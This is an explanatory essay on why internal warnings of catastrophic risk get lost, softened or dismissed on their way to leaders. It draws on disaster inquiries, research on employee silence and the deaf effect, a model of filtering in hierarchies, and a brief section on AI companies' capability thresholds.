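# Whether internal warnings of catastrophic risk reach leaders and are believed

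## What is an internal warning of catastrophe, and where can it fail?

An internal warning is a statement by someone inside an organisation, or working for it, that a course of action may cause serious harm. Inquiries into disasters often find such statements in memos, audit reports and the recollections of staff. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner built a theory of disasters around the question of what stops people from "acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information". Chris Ansell of the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management takes up the same question in *Disaster Incubation*.

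A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that the organisation could not undo it or compensate for it, such as mass deaths. Two AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

Take an invented case. A company is a week away from launching a rocket from a site just up the coast from a large city. The rocket carries a destruct system, which lets a safety officer blow it up over the sea if it strays. An engineer, going through old test records, finds that two out of twelve batteries of the type that powers this system failed when technicians shook them as hard as a launch would. If the rocket strays and the battery fails, nobody can stop it from coming down on the city. For her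 discovery to stop the launch, six things have to happen:

1. Noticing: she sees the two failures and works out what they imply.
2. Speaking: she tells someone.
3. Passing on: her supervisor, and whoever sits above the supervisor, carry the message upward with its substance intact.
4. Receiving: the launch director, who has the power to postpone, actually reads or hears it. (A memo lying unopened among four hundred others doesn't count.)
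5. Believing: the director accepts that the danger is real.
6. Acting: the director postpones the launch, or has the batteries replaced.

Her warning is credible if a careful, impartial judge with the evidence available that week would have taken it seriously, whatever the rocket does later. If the rocket flies perfectly straight, her warning was a false alarm, meaning a warning of a harm that would not have happened, but it was still credible. The blog essay *The Failure of Foresight* (2022) quotes Turner making a similar point about inquiries: "not every failure which is obvious now, would be obvious before the disaster."

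Suppose the engineer speaks up, but her supervisor doesn't want to be the person who stops a launch, and writes "battery margins under review" on the thirtieth slide of a presentation. The director approves the launch without learning that the destruct system may not work. This is a channel failure, in which either nobody voices the warning or someone blocks, delays or softens it before it reaches a person able to act. Psychologists call the supervisor's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect.

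Or the full memo reaches the director, who reads it and decides that the test rig must have damaged the batteries, since the same type has flown nine times without trouble. This is a credibility failure, because the warning reached someone who was able to act but did not believe it.

Or the director may believe the warning, at least in part, but launch anyway because the next launch window is four months away and the customer won't wait. This is a priority failure, in which a deadline, a cost or a competing goal outweighs the warning. The deaf effect, a decision-maker's failure to heed bad news they have been given, covers both the director who doesn't believe the warning and the one who launches despite believing it.

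"Failure" here only marks the point where a credible warning could no longer change the decision. The word is slightly loaded, because launching despite a warning is not always a mistake. A director who hears out a baseless warning and then launches has done the job properly. Even when the warning is credible, launching could be the right decision if the chance of harm is small enough and the drawbacks of delay are serious enough.

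These distinctions are easy to find in the literature on accidents, though usually not under separate names. *Sources of technology failure* (2023), an essay that discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, lists many organisational dysfunctions, including a unit that never receives the message to stop a hazardous operation, senior managers who lack the technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous alarm, and production pressure that makes managers resist a shutdown.

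### Telling the failures apart

A channel failure occurred if the decision-maker would have decided differently had they received the full message. If not, the warning was either disbelieved or outweighed. It was disbelieved if fully convincing the decision-maker would have changed the decision, and outweighed if even that would not have.

Suppose the battery failed two of twelve tests. This suggests roughly a 17% chance that it fails on launch day, though the estimate is very uncertain with so few tests. If the director would postpone for any chance above 5% but reads the memo and thinks the chance is 2%, this is a credibility failure, because believing the engineer's figure would have led the director to postpone. If the director accepts the 17% and launches anyway, this is a priority failure. Both failures can occur together, as when a director thinks the chance is 2% but wouldn't postpone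 for anything below 30%. That director disbelieves the warning and would have launched even if they had believed it.

Suppose the supervisor buries the warning, but the director would have dismissed it anyway. By this test, burying it made no difference to the launch, even though the warning never reached the director.

The failure is harder to classify when the director's disbelief is what led the supervisor to bury the warning. Perhaps the director berated the last person who proposed a delay, and everyone remembers. An inquiry would find no memo on the director's desk and would probably report a breakdown in communication. By the test, though, it is a credibility failure, because the full message would not have changed the director's decision. Silence can also make disbelief more likely. If ten engineers share a worry and nine keep quiet, the tenth looks like a lone alarmist, and the director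 has a better excuse for disbelief than the facts warrant.

Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that exploded in July 1988, shows how tangled this can be in practice. Two men reported smelling gas on the platform the day before, according to evidence that Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, collected. The press office of Occidental, the operator, said that such reports had gone to a foreman on board and had never reached the shore. On its face that is a channel failure. But four months earlier Occidental's own facilities engineering manager had reported in a memo that the platform's fire defences were "useless", and a former loss prevention manager said the company had also heard that the water system often didn't work. If those warnings did not move the company, it's doubtful that a smell of gas would have. Tombs adds that offshore workers kept quiet about safety for fear of losing future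 work, and that managers treated workers and their unions as a mistrusted source. (Tombs was writing before the public inquiry had reported, and relied partly on newspaper coverage of it, so the details deserve some caution.)

After a disaster, only the leader could say whether a warning that never reached them would have changed their decision, and they have every reason to say it would have. How they treated similar warnings that did reach them is usually better evidence.

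AI companies have tried to settle some of these matters before a warning arises. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to build a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company has said in advance that it will take stated precautions. OpenAI, for instance, has a threshold for models that give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that crossing a threshold triggers extra scrutiny, extra safeguards or both. A safety framework is the company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for, what follows from the results and who decides.

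In terms of the six steps, the evaluation is a way of noticing, the threshold sets in advance which results the company must take seriously, and the framework names who receives them and what action should follow. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which had set capability thresholds. The thresholds differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model can cross one and not the other. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. A test result that counts as a formal warning at one company might therefore be only a researcher's opinion at another.

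### Turner's incubation period

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. At Hixon in 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic crossing, and 11 people died. In 1973, a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed 50. *Man-Made Disasters* (Turner, 1978) widened the sample to 84 British inquiry reports.

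Turner described disasters as a sequence of six stages. An organisation starts with beliefs about hazards, and matching precautions, that everyone regards as adequate. During an incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event then shows that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster begins, rescue follows, and the organisation revises its beliefs.

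Turner gave four reasons why nobody notices: false assumptions, the difficulty of handling information in complex situations, out-of-date or ambiguous rules that let violations pass, and a reluctance to fear the worst. Hixon illustrates the first. *It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022) recounts that the people planning the transformer's journey worried about electricity arcing from the overhead wires. This real but lesser hazard drew their attention away from the train.

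Much of this happens at the noticing step, before any internal warning exists. Turner's scheme has little room for priority failure, because the incubation period contains only what people failed to perceive or misperceived. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* quotes a passage in which Turner was inclined to class an incident as an accident, not a disaster, if its sole cause was a poor response to a warning that people had recognised. His scheme does overlap with channel and credibility failure. The causes he lists include bad news that staff do not pass up to senior managers, which is a channel failure, and the dismissal of complaints from outsiders, which would be a credibility failure if the speakers were insiders.

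Aberfan had an internal warning as well. Years earlier an engineer had written a memorandum on sliding tips, and the tribunal judged that there would probably have been no disaster had people observed its warnings. Instead it was "put into a drawer and forgotten until 1965", in the tribunal's words, which the American Geophysical Union's blog (2016) reproduces. A channel failure seems to explain the years before 1965, but not what happened in the final year before the slide.

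Any theory based on inquiry reports is limited by which cases get investigated. The accident sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* also quotes, observed that investigators examine only the systems that failed, not those with the same characteristics that didn't. Turner's 84 reports can therefore show how warnings get lost before a disaster, but not how often organisations lose warnings without a disaster following.

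### Choo's three information impairments

Chun Wei Choo, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, drew on Turner to explain why organisations disregard warning signals. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) sorts the explanations into epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment.

People with an epistemic blind spot miss or ignore a signal because it doesn't fit what they already believe. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues about what looked like a coordinated effort by Bin Laden to send students to American flight schools. At the time, US intelligence generally expected an attack overseas. Epistemic blind spots are similar to credibility failures, but they also include signals that nobody recognised as a warning.

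In risk denial, people register the signal, often in a formal report, but discount it because of their values, norms and priorities. Choo's example is Vioxx, an arthritis drug made by Merck. A trial published in 2000 found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck's chief scientist e-mailed colleagues that the risks "are clearly there". The company argued that naproxen was protecting the patients who took it, and sold Vioxx for four more years. Choo's category applies whether Merck's leaders believed this argument or suspected the truth and preferred the sales. Choo says managers might ignore a warning because they think the risk is "small or acceptable", but these are different failures. Better evidence might change the decision of a manager who thinks the risk is small, whereas one who thinks it is acceptable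 already has that evidence.

In a structural impediment, people recognise a signal, but rules, roles and divisions between departments prevent them from responding properly. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, managers turned down three requests for pictures that might have shown damage from a foam strike. According to Choo, the requests had not gone through proper channels, the managers didn't think foam could be a critical threat, and they worried that taking pictures would delay the mission. These reasons correspond to channel, credibility and priority failure, respectively.

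Choo's other structural case does not fit neatly into the scheme of channel, credibility and priority. In 2003 a five-year-old boy at Children's Hospital Boston had a prolonged seizure after surgery. A specialist on the telephone ordered doses below the standard protocol. A resident was alarmed but did not intervene, and an intensive-care doctor thought the decision belonged to the specialist. By the time a senior doctor arrived, the boy had stopped breathing. The resident's silence is a channel failure, and the specialist's wish to protect later tests looks like a priority failure. But much of the trouble was that nobody in the room felt in charge, and the test above requires a decision-maker who knows the decision is theirs.

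Choo's categories describe why people failed to heed a signal, while channel, credibility and priority failure describe where the signal stopped. Choo's may well be more useful for understanding an organisation's culture, but the stopping point matters more for choosing a remedy, as Choo's account of Barings shows. In mid-1994 internal auditors at the British merchant bank reported that one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, was in charge of both trading and the back office that processed the trades, and they recommended separating the roles. The chief executive of the investment banking group, the finance director, the head of treasury and risk, and the chief operating officer all saw the report. By February 1995 nobody had separated the roles, and Leeson's losses of about a billion dollars had bankrupted the bank. It isn't clear whether the executives doubted the danger or tolerated it for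 the profits. Either way, a new hotline for reporting concerns would only have given them a finding they had already read.

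## Why do warnings stop before they reach the top?

The Barings auditors' report did reach the executives. After many industrial disasters, though, investigators find that people lower down knew of a dangerous condition but nobody with the power to deal with it had heard. *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) gives Chernobyl, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima as examples. In these channel failures, the warning stops either with the person who noticed the danger or in one of the offices above.

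### Deciding to speak

The mum effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, appears even when the messenger has nothing to lose. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed their experiment to remove other reasons for keeping quiet: past dealings with the recipient, a role such as subordinate or boss, a personal connection to the message, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good.

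Later experiments have mostly agreed, and Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the effect robust. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if they had been lost. Each card carried good or bad news for the addressee, of high or low importance. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. The finders had no career stake in passing on the news, so career worries can't explain this. The result is also discouraging for warnings of catastrophe, because they are bad news of the highest importance.

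People may be reluctant to pass on warnings partly out of kindness. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, found that messengers were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text or by email. A private fear of upsetting the recipient fit the results better than a wish to make a good impression.

Workplaces contain all the factors that Rosen and Tesser excluded. Several studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) review these studies in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They tentatively conclude that people filter information most when they hope for promotion and when they don't trust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

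In one study, researchers interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries while taking part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses that they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The concern people most often felt unable to raise was the incompetence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). One in five mentioned ethics or fairness.

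The interviewees' most common fear was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Milliken and colleagues argue that this label can harm a person's career even if nobody sets out to punish them, because coworkers trust them less and leave them out of discussions, which makes their work harder. A quarter of the interviewees gave a different reason, that speaking up would change nothing. Of the 34 who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 believed that coworkers knew about it and were keeping quiet too. So a leader who hears no warnings can't conclude that nobody is worried.

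The sample was small and young, and none of the main categories of concern involved physical danger. The figure of 34 out of 40 counts everyone who had ever held back a concern, so it doesn't show what share of concerns went unspoken. Someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would be among the 34.

People sometimes stay silent without weighing the risks, because they take for granted certain beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studied these beliefs. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that they kept people from making even suggestions that would have helped the company. A survey then checked whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The scores helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for people's personalities,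 attitudes and circumstances. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the explanation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

The five beliefs, which the blog summary From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists, are roughly these:

- The boss will take criticism of a practice as criticism of themselves.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
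- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for you.

The rocket engineer in the earlier example faces all of these obstacles. Her supervisor may have approved the battery. Two failures in twelve tests hardly count as solid data, and she has no replacement battery to offer. To warn the launch director, she would have to bypass her supervisor, and a launch review is about the most embarrassing place to raise the problem. She also wants to work on the next rocket, and speaking up might jeopardize that. Demanding solid data is especially harmful with catastrophic risks, because the evidence that would convince everyone may come only from the catastrophe itself.

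Researchers have since stopped treating silence as just the absence of voice. Knoll, Neves and colleagues point out in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that a person who says nothing may have nothing to say or may be deliberately holding back. Similarly, when an inquiry finds no memo, people may have failed to notice the danger or failed to speak up about it. Knoll and colleagues also report that reviews of the field treat two reasons for silence as the most important: feeling vulnerable, for instance because a manager has reacted badly before, and expecting that speaking up will be futile.

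Detert and Edmondson thought people learned their beliefs about speaking up early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll and colleagues suspected that workplaces teach them too. Among 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, they found that members of the same team, and of the same organisation, tended to hold similar beliefs. These shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open the manager and the organisation seemed. (The study didn't follow people over time, so like-minded people may simply have ended up together.)

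Feeling powerless can also keep employees silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that it played a key role in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, all by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. The effect was much weaker when people saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* People higher up hold back too. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* summarises a study of 439 full-time employees that found no difference in silence by gender, education or income.

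### What happens on the way up

Even when an engineer speaks up, a manager may refuse to pass the warning on, as NASA managers did with the requests for pictures of Columbia. A warning can also lose its force through a series of edits that each seem reasonable.

With two failures in twelve tests, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48% (a standard 95% confidence interval). The engineer writes all this down. Her supervisor has one slide and writes "failure rate about 17%, based on limited testing". The next manager up thinks a number based on so few tests will only cause confusion, and writes "some concern about battery reliability, tests continuing". Nobody has lied, but the director never learns that the evidence is compatible with a battery that fails almost half the time, and so can't ask the obvious question of how long it would take to test fifty more.

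Leaving out the uncertainty can make a risk look larger or smaller than the evidence supports. If the second manager had written "battery fails one time in six", the director would have been more alarmed than the tests justify. The mum effect makes a manager, who also wants to avoid an unpleasant conversation, more likely to drop the alarming half of the range.

Summaries can also hide risk when they reduce a judgement to a yes or a no. Suppose a director won't launch if the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. Three teams examine three unrelated parts, any of which could cause the disaster alone. Each team finds a 4% chance of failure and reports "acceptable" because that is under the limit. The director sees three acceptable ratings and launches, but the chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, more than twice the limit. Every team applied the director's standard correctly,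 but the director needed their estimates to work out the combined risk.

Chernov and colleagues asked people in charge of dangerous facilities why bad news gets stuck. They interviewed 100 executives at various levels from 65 companies in power, oil and gas, metals, chemicals, mining and other industries. Some of the reasons they heard for employees' silence resemble what the MBA students said about themselves, although the categories don't match exactly:

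| Reason for keeping quiet | Milliken and colleagues: 40 employees about themselves | Chernov and colleagues: 100 executives about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Blame or punishment | 22.5% (including lost promotion) | 63% |
| Lost income or career prospects | counted above | 48% |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% | 32% |
| Speaking up is pointless | 25% | 21% |
| A reputation as a troublemaker | 30% | 20% |

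One likely explanation for the difference is that in heavy industry, the person who reports a problem has often helped cause it. Chernov and colleagues note that employees may have broken safety rules to meet production targets set by their managers, so reporting the danger would mean admitting what they did. An office worker who thinks the boss is incompetent has nothing comparable to admit. It's also possible that executives overestimate how much their subordinates fear them, or that MBA students prefer not to describe themselves as afraid.

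The executives also explained why leaders don't want to hear warnings. The most common reason, given by 58 of them, was that fixing the problem would be expensive when owners had already imposed strict financial and production targets. Thirty-eight said that managers fear looking incompetent if a problem traces back to their own past decisions, and 36 said that a manager who hears of a problem then has to solve it. Twenty-seven said that senior managers prefer not to know, so that nobody can hold them responsible later. After several major accidents, senior executives did escape criminal liability by saying they hadn't known, while their subordinates were punished.

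When asked who creates a climate in which nobody talks about problems, 97 of the 100 managers interviewed put most of the blame on managers, and none put it mainly on employees. This deserves some weight because they were blaming their own group, though they may have had other managers in mind. The percentages are weaker evidence because they count how many interviewees mentioned each reason, which is a poor guide to how many warnings that reason stops.

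Middle managers have both sets of motives. They fear that their superiors will blame them for a problem, and they would rather not take responsibility for one that their subordinates report. Cost is the most common reason on the leaders' side, so many apparent communication failures may begin with leaders' priorities. Subordinates who have watched a leader choose the production target over repairs can guess what will happen to the next request and decide not to make it.

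### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

Even a fairly honest hierarchy loses most warnings if it has enough levels. If a sound warning has to pass through five levels, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, its chance of reaching the top is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the probability at each level is 0.6, that chance falls to 8%.

If the engineer can also send her warning through a second route of five other people, who decide independently of the first five, the warning is lost only when both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, so the warning has a 55% chance of reaching the top.

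Levels also stop false alarms, and they should be better at stopping those than at stopping sound warnings. If each passes on a false alarm with probability 0.3, then 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, arrive. To see how much this filtering is worth, suppose employees raise 1,000 warnings a year, of which 10 are sound:

| Arrangement | Sound warnings that arrive (of 10) | False alarms that arrive (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
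| No filter | 10 | 990 |
| One route, two levels | 6.4 | 89 |
| One route, five levels | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Two independent routes, five levels each | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Six independent routes, five levels each | 9.1 | 14 |

Without a filter, 1% of the warnings the director reads are sound. After five levels of filtering, more than half are, but two-thirds of the sound warnings have been lost. Adding routes recovers many of these with relatively few extra false alarms. Cutting the hierarchy to two levels gets about as many sound warnings through as adding a second route, but lets through nearly twenty times as many false alarms.

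The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed this kind of model to compare economic systems. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), fallible people judge good and bad projects and tell each other only whether they approve. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs everyone's approval, while in a polyarchy one person's approval is enough. Hierarchies reject more good projects than polyarchies but accept fewer bad ones. The model applies to warnings if approving a warning means passing it on. With *m* parallel routes of *n* levels each, and a probability *p* of getting past each level, the chance that a warning arrives is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᵐ*. The table uses this formula.

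The better arrangement depends on the stakes. Suppose there are two supervisors, and either one can forward a warning or both must agree to. The two rules give different results only when the supervisors disagree, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for a sound warning and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a false alarm. In the company above, letting either supervisor forward a warning would therefore pass on about 3 more sound warnings and 416 more false alarms a year. This is worthwhile if the benefit of hearing a sound warning is at least 130 times the harm of a false alarm. It clearly is for a rocket that might come down on a city, if a false alarm takes up only an afternoon of the director's time, but it probably isn't for complaints about the canteen.

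Sah and Stiglitz show that enough screeners in the right arrangement would make almost no mistakes, provided each does better than chance, but cost limits their number. They also find that, if cost depends only on the number of managers, it's better to split a very long hierarchy into two or more parallel ones.

All of this assumes that each person decides independently, which is rarely true inside one company. Suppose everyone decides according to the director's mood. Four days out of five the mood is good and every level passes the warning on, and on the fifth day nobody does. Each level still passes on 80% of sound warnings, but now 80% of them reach the top instead of 33%. A second route adds nothing, because it's blocked on the same days as the first. Assuming independence can therefore lead us to underestimate how many warnings get through a single chain and overestimate how much a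 second route helps. Knoll and colleagues found that people in the same organisation share beliefs about speaking up, which suggests that the second error matters in practice.

Levels that rely on the same evidence also filter out fewer false alarms. If all five levels trust the same faulty test rig, a false alarm that convinces one of them convinces them all, and 30% of false alarms get through instead of the 0.2% that would if each level judged independently.

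Adding a second route for warnings may also make screeners stricter. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), people who screen in parallel set a stricter standard than people who screen in series, because nobody will check what they approve and because some of what reaches them has already been rejected elsewhere. Staff on the second route might do the same if they guess that many callers have already tried a supervisor without success, and that would lower the 55%.

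More routes also don't help if nobody gives the warning. Both of the engineer's routes start with her, so if she has only an even chance of speaking up, the chance that her warning reaches the top falls from 55% to 27%.

### Leaders can't read everything

A director who spent an hour on each of 1,000 warnings would use up half a working year, and 990 of those hours would go on false alarms. On this view, a director who is to do any other work has to miss some sound warnings, and people who complain after a disaster that "the information was there" overlook how much other information the director had. Chernov and colleagues largely accept the point. They say that no company can manage every risk at once, and that managers without clear priorities can't tell what is important. They also caution against collecting warnings about critical risks only from lower-level employees, because the extra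 noise can obscure the true picture.

This argument supports filtering warnings, but not leaving the filtering to whoever is next in line. The arithmetic depends on each level passing on sound warnings more often than false ones. A supervisor who approved the battery has reasons to stop the warning whether or not it's sound, and may be more likely to stop it when the evidence is stronger.

Whether a warning reaches the top also depends on what supervisors judge it by. Chernov and colleagues recommend ranking risks by severity, so that those which threaten the whole enterprise go quickly to the top while managers lower down handle the rest. A supervisor following this rule only has to judge how bad the harm would be if the warning were true, and can leave someone with more time and expertise to judge whether it is true. If 50 of the 1,000 warnings concern mass deaths and each level passes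 on 98% of those, about 45 of them (90%) reach the director, which is roughly a week's reading.

The weak point is how employees sort serious risks from routine problems. Twenty-two of the 100 executives said that employees don't fully understand the risks they run and lack the training or experience to judge how serious those risks are. A new technician who has never learned what the battery powers would file two failures in twelve as routine maintenance, and a supervisor who does know might do the same.

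## Why do leaders dismiss warnings they have received?

In the late 1990s Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who study information systems, interviewed auditors who had warned that a software project was failing. Managers had ignored them, and in the worst cases fired them. Keil and Robey called this the deaf effect, according to *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, a thesis chapter on how to reduce it. Software projects suit this kind of research because so many go wrong. The chapter reports that 30–40% of software projects keep receiving funding even though they are failing.

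### The messenger's standing

In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) had people play a decision-maker whose project was in trouble, and varied the credibility of the auditor who reported the trouble. The less credible auditor was less credible partly because of a reputation for raising false alarms (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016, *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*). People found the warning less relevant when it came from this auditor, and the less relevant they found it, the more willing they were to continue the project.

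In a follow-up with 105 undergraduates, each student led a project and had just received a report of serious problems. They could put the system into use or hold it back for more testing. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) found that students took the report less seriously if the person making it wasn't credible, or if reporting problems wasn't part of that person's job. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes the same pattern, possibly in the same students, and found that men were more likely than women to disregard the report. Sarens and Nuijten regard the evidence on the messenger's job as only partial. If the job does matter, the rocket engineer who came across old test records while doing something else would probably be taken less seriously than a safety auditor with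 the same records.

Discounting an auditor who has raised many false alarms may be good judgement, but discounting one for being unfriendly is harder to defend. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) tested whether people do this. Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) describe the experiment in detail, in Dutch, in *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten*. Participants read about a project that was supposed to earn €60 million. An internal auditor had found large gaps in the testing and warned that the project now had a one-in-three chance of earning the €60 million and would otherwise earn nothing. Stopping immediately would earn €20 million. Some participants read that the auditor had a history of being a partner to project managers, and others read that the auditor had been an opponent.

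The first experiment also varied the wording. One group read the figures as gains, as above, and the other read them as shortfalls from the plan, so that stopping meant earning €40 million less than promised. The second experiment instead varied how much control participants felt they had, for example by telling them the project's experts were close by or far away. Two later experiments with Belgian students reused the scenario.

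| What differed | Participants | Effect on willingness to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor a partner, not an opponent | 200 students | −0.38 |
| Auditor a partner, not an opponent | 134 executive master's students | −0.34 |
| Auditor a partner, not an opponent | 103 Belgian students | −0.44 |
| Warning worded as gains, not losses | 200 students | −0.33 |
| Stronger sense of control | 134 executive master's students | +0.36 |
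| Top management backs the auditor | 78 Belgian students | no significant effect |

If all of these are standardised regression coefficients, the auditor's standing explains roughly 12% to 19% of the variation in people's willingness to continue. That is a lot for something that doesn't affect whether the software works, though other factors explain most of the variation. A sense of control mattered about as much as the auditor's standing, and participants who felt most in control reacted most strongly to whether the auditor was a friend.

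The effect of wording fits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. For the launch director, postponing probably feels like a certain loss of four months, and launching like a gamble that might avoid it. Auditors tend to describe problems as losses, such as a missed standard or a missed deadline, and so may encourage the gamble they are warning against. When the warning was about losses, who gave it hardly mattered.

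*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* (last row of the table) had a surprising result. Support from top management made managers more willing to listen to an auditor only if they saw the auditor as an opponent. It may have been counterproductive when the auditor was a partner.

Nuijten and colleagues found that people thought the project less risky when the warning came from an opponent. The source changed their belief and not just their willingness to act, so the experiments are evidence about credibility failure. They don't show that participants were foolish, however. Continuing offered a one-in-three chance of €60 million, which is worth €20 million on average. Stopping would earn the same amount, so neither choice was a mistake. And at least in the Belgian versions, the description of the hostile auditor ended with the words "an opponent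 who is not to be trusted", so participants who trusted the auditor less were arguably just following the instructions.

### Power

Leaders have power, and several experiments suggest that power makes people listen less. The usual method is to ask someone for an estimate, show them another person's estimate, and let them revise their own. The weight they give the advice is how far they move toward it, divided by the gap between the two original estimates. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, sees a guess of 170 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

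People generally give advice too little weight. If someone guesses that an object weighs 150 pounds, an adviser guesses 170, and the true figure is 162, the guesses are off by 12 and 8 pounds, but their average of 160 is off by only 2. Averaging works well when the two guesses often fall on opposite sides of the truth and there's no good way to tell which is better.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, 208 people about to start a business degree, who had an average of seven subordinates each, rated their own power and confidence at work, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. Those who felt more powerful took less advice. The second study found the same in an estimation task. The last two made some participants feel more powerful than others, and their results suggest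 that feeling powerful causes people to take less advice. Greater confidence in their own judgement seemed to explain much of the effect. In the fourth study, the powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

This result could have been different. See and colleagues point out that powerful people are often better at focusing on whatever serves their goals, and advice that improves an estimate serves the goal of being right.

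People who feel powerful may discount good advice as well as bad. *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments on this. In the first, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs, earning a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. They then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. The more powerful they felt, the less they relied on advice in the next round. The later experiments varied whether the adviser was an expert. Participants with little or ordinary power relied more on experts than on novices, but those who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The researchers' explanation is that powerful people see an expert's advice as a threat to their standing and respond by becoming more sure of themselves. Powerful participants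 did favour experts when the researchers got them to feel cooperative towards their advisers.

How much a leader can discount a warning and still act on it depends on how much risk they will accept. Take again the launch director who puts the battery's chance of failing at 2%, against the engineer's 17%, and postpones for anything above 5%. The director will postpone if they give the engineer's figure a weight of more than 0.2, because 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5. They can therefore strongly favor their own estimate and still make the decision the engineer wants. With a limit of 10%, the engineer's figure would need a weight of more than 0.53, which is a lot to expect from someone who already has an opinion.

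The finding that powerful people stop distinguishing experts from novices needs more caution than the finding that they take less advice. In 2025 Harvard University revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers behind the finding about experts, after finding research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. See and colleagues' work, which didn't involve Gino, supports only the finding that powerful people take less advice.

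### Insecurity and rivalry

Managers who doubt themselves also reject what their staff tell them, so confidence can't fully explain why leaders dismiss warnings. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel report a field study in which managers who were less confident that they could do what people expect of a manager asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants doubt their competence as managers. These participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to carry out the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness seemed to explain the effect.

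Fast and colleagues blame too little confidence and See and colleagues too much, but these explanations are compatible because the two groups measured different things. A newly promoted director can be sure that the battery is fine but unsure whether they deserve the job. A promotion might produce both feelings by giving someone more power and higher expectations to meet. The remedies differ, because evidence that the director's past estimates were wrong should help with overconfidence but could make an insecure director more defensive.

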